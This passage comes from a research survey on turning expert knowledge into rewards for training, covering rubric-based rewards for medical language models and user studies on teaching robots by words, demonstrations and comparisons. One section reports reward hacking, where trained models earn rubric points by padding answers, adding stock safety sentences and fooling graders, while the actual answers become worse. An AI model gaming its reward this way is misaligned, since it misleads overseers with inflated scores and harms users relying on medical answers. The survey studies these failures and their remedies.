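In this method, the researchers chose the four weights by hand. A language model wrote between 7 and 20 criteria for each question, based on a reference answer, and labeled each one. A clinician could easily choose the labels instead, but would still find it hard to decide how much weight each label should carry. Gunjal and colleagues acknowledge that fixed weights can be brittle and difficult to tune. In their other version, which achieved the best results overall, the grader reads all the criteria with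 their labels and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. Nobody has to choose weights, but the grader still weighs the criteria somehow, and the clinician can no longer see how much the ambulance criterion counted.

### What physicians wrote for HealthBench

The best-known rubrics by domain experts belong to HealthBench (2025), a test of how well language models handle conversations about health. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it contains 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. Each conversation has its own physician-written rubric, which assigns positive points to desirable content and negative points to undesirable content.

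HealthBench adds up the points of all the criteria that an answer meets, including the negative ones, and divides the total by the sum of the positive points. Suppose that in the example the first three criteria are worth 10, 7 and 3 points, and suggesting a home remedy loses 9 points. Answer A scores 17/20 = 0.85, and D scores (3 − 9)/20 = −0.30. B and C both score 0.50, and the earlier formula also gives them equal scores. An answer that only says "I can't help with that" gets 0, whereas under the earlier formula it would get 0.31 because it avoids home remedies. So with the same criteria and relative weights, the way a designer counts penalties determines whether an answer that says nothing useful earns a reward.

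Gunjal and colleagues also tested whether it matters who writes the criteria. They used 3,500 HealthBench conversations for training and 1,000 others for testing:

| Source of the training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| A rating from 1 to 10 without a rubric | 23.9% |
| A rating based on comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
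| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, based on reference answers | 35.9% |

The physicians' rubrics were about as useful as those a language model derived from good answers. Expert knowledge still seems to matter, since the model-written rubrics did worse without reference answers, but experts may not have to supply it as a list of criteria. Physicians who find it easier to write or approve a good answer could do that and leave the criteria to a model. In another experiment, general criteria such as "the response is concise", applied to every prompt, did worse than specific ones.

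These results depend on a fairly weak grader. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, provided the training rewards and also graded the main HealthBench results, so some of the gains over rubric-free training could come from answers that it mistakenly scores too high.

### A hundred expert judgements as a reward

Writing rubrics for thousands of conversations takes many experts. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) aimed to use only about a hundred expert judgements. They work for the investment company Vanguard, where language models search large collections of documents. Their model rewrites a user's question into a better search query, and judging which of two queries is better takes expertise.

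Experts graded about 100 rewritten questions from 0 to 2 and explained their grades. The researchers condensed the explanations into four criteria, with weights that came from the experts:

- the query keeps the user's intention (0.35)
- it contains the important names, dates and terms (0.25)
- it is specific and unambiguous (0.25)
- it is a clean, single-line query (0.15)

A grading model scores each criterion 0, 1 or 2. If a query gets 2, 1, 1 and 2, its rubric score is 0.35 + 0.125 + 0.125 + 0.15 = 0.75. The final reward combines this score with an automatic measure of the search results.

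Partial scores matter because GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group. Suppose the reward is 1 if the search finds the answer and 0 if it doesn't, and the model succeeds one time in ten. The chance that all eight queries in a group fail is then 0.9⁸, or 43%. When that happens, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that question. With the rubric, a query that keeps the important name scores higher than one that loses it, even if both searches fail. Bansal and colleagues call such a reward *dense* and the all-or-nothing kind *sparse*.

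Recall@3 in the table is the share of questions for which one of the first three search results contains the answer. MRR@3 also weights the answer by position, counting it as 1 in first place, 1/2 in second and 1/3 in third. The last column gives the share of groups in which the rewards differed.

| Query | Recall@3 | MRR@3 | Groups with differing rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's question, unchanged | 71.9% | 0.630 | – |
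| Rewritten, sparse reward | 68.0% | 0.589 | 6.5% |
| Rewritten, dense reward from search results only | 71.9% | 0.630 | 41.4% |
| Rewritten, dense reward with the expert rubric | 74.0% | 0.655 | 44.6% |

The rubric improved Recall@3 by 2.1 percentage points and MRR@3 by about 2.6 over searching with the unchanged question. The paper's headline gains, up to 6 points in Recall@3 and 6.7 in MRR@3, are larger because they are measured against a model trained with the sparse reward, which made searches worse than leaving the question unchanged. The improvement over the unchanged question is modest for a hundred judgements. It seems to come from the experts' criteria, because a dense reward without them did not improve results at this search depth.

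Recall@3 barely changed with the rubric's share of the reward, staying between 73.6% and 74.0% at shares of 15%, 30% and 45%. The researchers did not vary the four expert weights in the same way.

The study's questions came from Natural Questions, a public collection of general-knowledge questions with known correct answers, rather than from financial documents. The study therefore doesn't show that a hundred judgements are enough for a subject with its own regulations and vocabulary. It also used the same hundred examples to develop the rubric and to check it, which is a weaker check than using new examples.

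### Satisfying a rubric without its purpose

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that systems exploit rewards because a single number compresses too much. On this view, separate written criteria leave fewer loopholes. But the model still trains on one number in the end, and it can learn to earn points in ways the expert did not intend. Mahmoud and colleagues cite a 2025 study by He and colleagues in which models learned to fool the grader with long evaluations of their own answers.

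Mahmoud and colleagues examined two ways this goes wrong. They trained a small 2024 model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and scientific questions and had a panel of three stronger models check the results. In the first failure, the grader awards points for criteria the answer doesn't meet. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of newly earned medical criteria early in training and 65% later. With a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

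The errors followed a few patterns. The grader accepted one half of a two-part requirement, credited something the answer only implied, or accepted a related statement instead of the exact one. In the ambulance example, it might accept "seek medical advice" as a call for emergency care. The stronger grader made far fewer errors, but in nearly the same proportions.

The second kind of failure occurs even if the grader applies the rubric correctly. After training on medical questions with the stronger grader, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, it preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4%. The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7, again without the rubric:

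| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had almost tripled in length, from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. In the rubrics, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something and only 8.6% for being correct or leaving something out, so a longer answer had more chances to earn points. The share of safety criteria met, such as advising the user to consult a healthcare provider, rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, although the panel rated the answers slightly less safe. Clinicians write such criteria so that people with worrying symptoms get help, but a model can earn the same points by ending every answer with a standard sentence.

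The size of the decline is less certain than its direction. No person compared the complete answers, and the panel had instructions to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one, which favours the starting model. On HealthBench questions, where the answers grew less, the overall rating fell by only 0.24. A more capable model might also make fewer mistakes in longer answers.

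Better graders are the most obvious remedy, and in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments the stronger grader roughly halved the overall decline in quality. Stopping training earlier also helps. The medical model trained with the weaker grader reached its best HealthBench score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. To find when to stop without a panel, the researchers had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score in all four main training runs.

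*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that, in a weighted sum, easy criteria can make up for a missed critical one, as they did for answer B. Another remedy is therefore to group criteria so that an answer earns their points only if it meets all of them. Suppose the ambulance and the ban on home remedies form one item worth 1.9. Answer A still gets 0.90 and C still gets 0.66, but B falls to 0.34. This is below the answers' new average of 0.50, so training makes B less likely. The clinician only has to say which criteria belong together, which is easier than setting a weight.

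*Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead leaves out some criteria at random in each training step, so that the model cannot adapt to one fixed list. It measures success by how much the training grader overrates answers compared with a stronger grader. This comparison detects the first kind of failure, but if both graders use the same incomplete rubric, they can both overrate a bad answer. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues that such methods don't fix defects in the rubric itself, and tries to repair them before training starts.

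Mahmoud and colleagues suggest giving more weight to mistakes, adding criteria that penalize specific mistakes, and updating the rubric during training. A physician can list the facts that an answer about chest pain should contain, but can hardly list every way it might mislead, so some missing criteria will become apparent only when somebody reads what the trained model writes.

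## Does advising in words cost the expert less effort than setting numbers?

A direct test would have the same drivers or nurses write rules for a task and also set reward values for it, and would compare what each job cost them. No published study seems to have done this. The evidence comes from experiments that cover parts of the question, and they don't all mean the same thing by effort, which can refer to

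- the time that a person spends teaching
- the number of interactions, such as rules, answers or demonstrations
- the mental load, or how demanding and frustrating the work feels
- the machine-learning knowledge that the work requires

A method can reduce one kind of effort and increase another. "Stop fully at all stop signs" is a single interaction and takes two seconds to say, but an instructor may need 15 minutes to think of the exceptions. ADVISE reduced the number of questions in simulation, but nobody timed an expert answering one. In Cakmak and Thomaz's experiment, people took about twice as long to answer a general question as a specific one, so halving the number of questions by making them general may save no time.

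Several of the studies below measure mental load with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. The overall score combines all six, so physical work, such as pushing a heavy robot arm, also raises it.

### Machine-learning knowledge

*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) is the closest thing to a direct test. In its experiment, people without AI expertise specified what a machine should do, either as a goal or as a reward function, and predicted what a machine would do when given one or the other. A goal lists facts that should be true at the end, such as "the car is at the station". The participants strongly preferred goals and found them more intuitive, but were about as accurate with rewards. The researchers also measured time and workload, but their main findings concern accuracy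 and preference.

Rani and colleagues call the equal accuracy surprising. It contrasts with Hungry-Thirsty, where about half of the trained participants chose rewards that failed in the hardest layouts. The tasks may explain much of the difference, since actions in the newer study always had the same effect, whereas thirst in Hungry-Thirsty came at random. Rani and colleagues also point out that anyone with a correct goal can turn it into a correct reward function by rewarding the machine only for finishing when the goal's facts are true. Discounting then makes the machine finish as soon as possible, and nobody has to add up rewards that recur at every step.

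Their definition of a correct specification is also fairly generous. It only requires the intended behaviour to be one of the best, so even a reward of zero everywhere counts as correct. They treat this as a separate fault, called underspecification.

Goals also differ from the rules a driving instructor gives. In this framework the best plan is the shortest one that reaches the goal, so a car need not stop on the way unless the goal includes the stop. The study therefore compares rewards with descriptions of outcomes, and does not show how well rules about conduct would work.

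*The End of Reward Engineering* (Su, Sun and Yu, 2026) proposes but does not run an experiment with 20 machine-learning researchers, 20 software engineers and 20 domain experts, such as logistics managers. Each person would see some objectives as about 20 lines of reward code and others as about two sentences of English. They would predict what the system will do, find the cause of a fault and propose a correction. The experiment would mostly test how well people read objectives, and a manager who understands two clear sentences may still find it hard to write them.

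The effort of setting numbers also depends on how people set them. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), people chose four weights for a robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. They sometimes looked for one set of weights that worked in every environment, and sometimes tuned a separate set for each environment, which an algorithm then combined. Tuning separate sets was faster, felt easier and led to better behaviour. Muslimani and colleagues' alignment score likewise reduced the workload of tuning rewards for Lunar Lander. A fair test would have to compare verbal advice with tools like these, not only with setting numbers unaided.

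### Time and number of interactions

One rule can replace thousands of separate preferences if a program can find all the states the rule covers. It is harder to tell whether people also spend less time, because most experiments fix the number of inputs in advance. But *Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening and Feigh, 2019) let people stop when they were satisfied or had had enough.

Twenty-four people, aged 18 to 62, each trained two agents to rescue an injured person after a radiation leak. They taught one agent by saying "up", "down", "left" or "right", and the other by commenting on what it had just done, for example "That's great". A program classified each comment as positive or negative, and the second agent used policy shaping, an established method for learning from praise and criticism.

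The first agent treats advice like a push. After "right", it keeps moving right for a set number of steps, then returns to choosing its own actions. It also remembers the advice in each state it passed through and follows it again there, unless the person says something different. In simulation, with advice lasting five steps, "down" and "right" were enough for the agent to complete the rescue in 10 steps for 102 points, on a route beside the radiation. Four pieces of advice took it around the radiation in 12 steps for 100 points. The agent kept to this longer route despite the lower score, whereas a learner that can override its advice might have gone back to the shorter one.

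People spent significantly less time training the agent that took directions (p < 0.001) and found it less frustrating (p = 0.005), and it performed better. The number of inputs did not differ significantly (p = 0.26). Krening and Feigh conclude that the two methods took equal effort, but a similar number of inputs in less time means people gave directions faster, and a one-word direction may take less thought than a judgement.

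Both methods used speech, so the experiment compares two kinds of verbal teaching, not words with numbers. Some of the frustration may also have come from the program that classified the comments, which the other agent didn't need. Advice about four directions on a grid is also much simpler than what a nurse knows about a ward.

Participants said they were frustrated when they felt powerless or couldn't understand the agent's choices, and also by complicated instructions and slow responses. Krening and Feigh had earlier found that an agent is more frustrating when it follows advice only some of the time, because it seems to disregard the person. Methods that let a learner gradually abandon advice could frustrate people in the same way, even when the learner is right to abandon it.

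The simulations also show why counting a simulated expert's inputs is a risky way to measure a person's effort. One simulated adviser spoke in only 20% of the steps, chosen at random, and the agent repeatedly walked into walls because it was still following old advice. A person watching would have corrected it at once.

How much a single message achieves also depends on its type. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) had people act as guides for tourists picking mushrooms. A guide could either name a mushroom to pick (an instruction) or give the value of one feature, such as −2 for blue (a description). The guide saw the tourist's first patch of mushrooms and knew how many unseen patches would follow.

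In an invented example, an instruction earns the tourist 2 points at the first patch but only 0.2 on average at later ones, where the named mushroom may not grow. A description earns 1 point at every patch. The totals are then:

| Patches visited | Instruction | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 4.0 |

The longer the tourist has to manage alone, the more useful a description is. The 99 participants whose data the researchers kept wrote 2,772 messages, which roughly followed this pattern. They favoured instructions for tourists who would visit only one patch and descriptions for tourists who would visit two or four. All but three participants used both.

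One message was also quite useful to a simulated learner. The researchers added up how far the learner's first 25 choices fell short of the best possible ones. The total was 9.55 for a learner that received a message and considered why the guide might have chosen it, compared with 12.14 for a learner that had to find out everything by itself.

This experiment cannot show that words are easier than numbers, because every description contained a reward value and the researchers didn't measure effort. People picked their messages from menus. Choosing a description took more work, so the researchers cut the number of possible descriptions from 30 to 16 to compensate. "Stop at all stop signs" fits neither category, because it is about conduct, like an instruction, but covers future situations, like a description.

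A guide could sometimes improve a tourist's choices by exaggerating, for instance by saying that spots were worth 2 when they were worth 1, but participants regularly gave the true value. This habit can also cause trouble when people set rewards. Honest scores for single situations caused similar trouble in Hungry-Thirsty.

### Mental load

People usually find it natural to talk about a task, but a required format can make it less natural. In *Learning From Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL*, Krening, Harrison and colleagues (2017) asked five people to explain the video game Mario Bros., in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and chasms. The participants first explained the game however they liked. Then they had to name one action for each object they could remember by completing the sentence "When Mario encounters an object, he should do this action." Finally, they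 filled in a form that listed the objects, with pictures, and the possible actions.

The fixed sentence increased the number of usable statements from 19 to 27, but almost all of them were "jump", and a character that only jumps on the spot eventually loses. The answers became varied again on the form. Krening and colleagues blame the repetition on the mental load of remembering objects and actions while fitting them into a sentence.

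That explanation is plausible, but the researchers inferred the load from the poor advice rather than measuring it. All five participants also used the three formats in the same order. Another possible cause is that the sentence had room for only one action, while several participants wanted to describe a sequence, such as speeding up and then jumping over a chasm. Someone who had to reduce that sequence to one word would probably choose "jump".

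Preference advice also has a fixed format. The Mario results suggest that a program should display the states and actions, so that the expert only has to sort them.

Using words can also be more tiring than the alternative. *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026) compared people using an editing program called cartokit by typing requests in ordinary language, by changing things directly on the screen, or with both options. Their workload was markedly higher with typed requests alone than with both, while adding typed requests to direct editing made no significant difference. Editing is different from teaching a learner, but the result is a reason not to assume that language always reduces the load.

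### When the robot names what it is uncertain about

Two 2026 studies reverse the roles, with the robot describing in plain language what it has not learned well and the person responding with a movement or a choice. In the first, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, May), people guided a real robot arm by hand while it carried a mug across a table. The mug had to stay upright and close to the table, and the arm had to keep away from a laptop and from people.

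The method measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations. Suppose someone always keeps the mug upright but passes the laptop at 10, 25 and 40 cm. They may not care about the distance to the laptop, or they may have been too busy with the mug to control it. The robot cannot tell which from the recordings, so it says it is uncertain how to handle that distance and asks for demonstrations that focus on it. This request is easier to answer than a question about one of ADVISE's unnamed clusters. But like ADVISE, the method would probably miss a consistent bad habit.

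Twelve people gave additional demonstrations under three conditions. They got no hint, watched the robot's attempt first, or heard which feature was uncertain. The researchers made sure the named feature was always the right one.

| | No hint | Robot's attempt | Named feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in reward accuracy | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 |
| Workload score | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
| Seconds per demonstration | 17.3 | 14.6 | 16.6 |
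| People who preferred it | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Reward accuracy measures how good the movements favoured by the learned reward function truly are, on a scale from 0 for the worst movement to 1 for the best. Naming the feature raised it by only about 0.04 compared with the other conditions, a small but statistically significant gain (p < 0.001). The differences in workload, time and preference could all be due to chance.

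Most of the gain in accuracy came from the algorithm giving more weight to the feature it knew the person had focused on. Without the extra weight, the new demonstrations from the third condition lowered accuracy by 0.017, which was as bad as the other conditions. When all three conditions used the extra weight, they no longer differed significantly. Merker and colleagues reasonably argue that the weighting is justified only if the robot has told people what to focus on. So the message was useful mainly because it let the algorithm interpret the demonstrations correctly, and there is little evidence that it made the demonstrations themselves much better.

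The second study, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, followed in October and replaced the additional demonstrations with comparisons. The robot shows two simulated movements, and the person picks the better one. The algorithm keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards its estimates for the poorly taught ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then selects the questions that should tell it most, which mainly concern the poorly taught features. The probability that the person picks movement A over movement B is

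$$P(A) = \frac{e^{\sum_l \beta_l w_l \phi_l(A)}}{e^{\sum_l \beta_l w_l \phi_l(A)} + e^{\sum_l \beta_l w_l \phi_l(B)}}$$

Here φ is a movement's score on a feature, w is the feature's weight, and β is the attention the person gives it. In an invented example, movement A scores 0.8 for distance to the laptop and 0.5 for keeping the mug upright, while B scores 0.5 and 0.9. β times w is 10 for each feature the person considers. Someone who considers both features has a 73% chance of preferring B, while someone who looks only at the laptop has a 95% chance of preferring A. An algorithm that didn't know about this focus would wrongly conclude that keeping the mug upright hardly matters.

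Another twelve people answered ten questions for each of two tasks under all four combinations of question selection (old or new) and feature naming (with or without). Both the new question selection and the named feature improved reward accuracy (p < 0.001 for each), and together they improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. Naming the feature also made the questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer, and it reduced workload (p = 0.002). It did not significantly help people feel that they could express what the robot needed to learn, and their rankings of the four combinations showed no significant preference. The new question selection had no effect on workload, so it seems to have improved accuracy without requiring extra effort from participants.

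Merker and colleagues compared these results with those of the people who had moved the arm in May after hearing the uncertain feature. Physical demand was far lower for the comparison questions (3.8 against 31.7). Overall workload was about seven points lower, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.205), and the difference shrank to less than three points when physical demand was excluded. Different people did each task, with one group answering 20 questions and the other giving six demonstrations plus practice.

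Focusing on one feature also leaves open how to balance it against the others. In simulations with a single poorly taught feature, accuracy peaked after a few questions and then declined because the answers lacked this information. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature. Directing someone's attention can reveal what they want for the laptop, but someone still has to decide how much tilt is acceptable in exchange for ten more centimetres of distance.

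Participants in both studies worked towards objectives the researchers gave them, and none took part as a domain expert. The table lists what each main user study measured.

| Study | Time | Interactions | Mental load | Machine-learning knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rani and colleagues | Measured | Not the focus | Measured | People without AI expertise set rewards |
| Krening and Feigh | Measured | Counted | Frustration ratings | Not compared |
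| Sumers and colleagues | Not measured | One message per tourist | Not measured | Not compared |
| Krening and colleagues | Not measured | Usable statements counted | Inferred from the advice | Not compared |
| Merker and colleagues, May | Measured | Fixed | Measured | Not compared |
| Merker and colleagues, October | Not reported | Fixed | Measured | Not compared |

The best argument that words save effort is that they require less knowledge of machine learning. An instructor can state a rule without knowing what a discount factor is. But non-experts could handle simple rewards in the one comparison that included them, and there is still no direct evidence that rules take less mental effort than reward values.

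### Work that moves elsewhere

When an expert saves effort by using words, someone else may have to do more work. A program had to decide which sentences in the Mario players' free-form explanations recommended an action and which warned against one. At first it got only 56% of them right, misreading "If you see a shell shooting at you, jump to avoid it" as a warning, for example. Splitting sentences into clauses raised the accuracy to 83%. Krening and colleagues trained the agents using the answers from the form, where people had already matched objects to actions, so the learning results leave out most of the work of translation.

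Computers now do some of the work. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that the many comparisons in EARS need far more language-model output than directly asking for a reward function. The extra output is easier to accept than using more of an expert's time, and its cost will probably fall.

The expert usually has to do the checking. People who rated videos for Qian and colleagues took an average of 14 minutes to complete the study, which covered a handful of short instructions in two simulated tasks. Checking a set of hospital rules would take much longer. Su and colleagues suggest that people should approve every change to a reward function in safety-critical uses, so an expert who has given one piece of advice may have to review several versions of the reward function.

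Watching the system does not always reveal what is wrong, either. In the May study, people who saw the robot's attempt often misidentified the feature it had failed to learn. The raters who watched Qian and colleagues' videos had an easier job because they knew which instruction to look for.

Ambiguous wording can add still more time. When the robot said that it was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some participants demonstrated a comfortable working distance and moved closer than before, while others moved as far away as they could. These two interpretations changed the learned reward in opposite directions. Merker and colleagues suggest adding pictures of the intended behaviour. Su and colleagues give another example of ambiguity, "agents should cooperate", which could mean sharing resources, staying out of each other's way or actively helping.

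*The Human–VLA Communication Gap* (2026) examines what people leave implicit when they instruct robots, using 750 instructions from 50 students who watched videos of 15 robot tasks. When an expert's advice has such gaps, the programmer can guess what the expert meant, which saves the expert time but may make the rule wrong, or ask the expert to spend more time explaining.

### Skills that are hard to put into words

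People can use tacit knowledge without being able to state it. An experienced nurse may feel when a needle has entered a vein, and a pilot may sense the right moment to raise the nose before touchdown. If asked for a rule, the pilot might say "just before the runway", but that doesn't tell a learner how to recognize the moment.

None of the five players in the Mario study mentioned a distance or a speed. They advised jumping on enemies but didn't say how close an enemy should be or how long to hold down the key. The agent had to learn by trial and error that jumping quickly to the right works when an enemy is to the right and neither too near nor too far away. Trial and error is acceptable in a video game, but not for a robot learning to insert needles, because it could miss hundreds of veins before it learned.

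Greater skill may even make people say less. The most experienced player gave the fewest details and assumed that the agent already knew which actions existed, while the least experienced gave the most. With only five people, this is little more than an anecdote. Some omissions happened because people needed a reminder, not because their skill was tacit. No one mentioned chasms when explaining freely, although chasms killed more characters than anything else. Three people mentioned them in the fixed sentences, and all five gave advice about them when the form listed them.

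When a reminder isn't enough, demonstrations have a strong advantage because they can capture timing, angle and force without anyone having to name them. They can also be quick, and moving the mug took only about 16 seconds per demonstration. Comparisons require even less of the expert, who only has to recognise good work. A pilot can tell a smooth landing from a rough one without knowing what made the difference, and can judge landings that would be too dangerous to demonstrate. Showing the expert the robot's attempt first may also help. One participant preferred this, finding it easier to make the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory" than to respond to a description of what the robot hadn't understood.

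Both methods still depend on what the system can sense. If the nurse relies on feeling resistance in the needle and the recording contains only video, the demonstrations may omit the crucial information, just as a spoken rule would. Each comparison also provides little information. Ten choices between two options can distinguish at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 reward functions, which is not many for a skill with dozens of fine adjustments.

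An expert can use different methods for different parts of a task. For example, a nurse can tell a robot in one sentence to check the patient's identity before every injection, and then guide its arm to show how to insert the needle.
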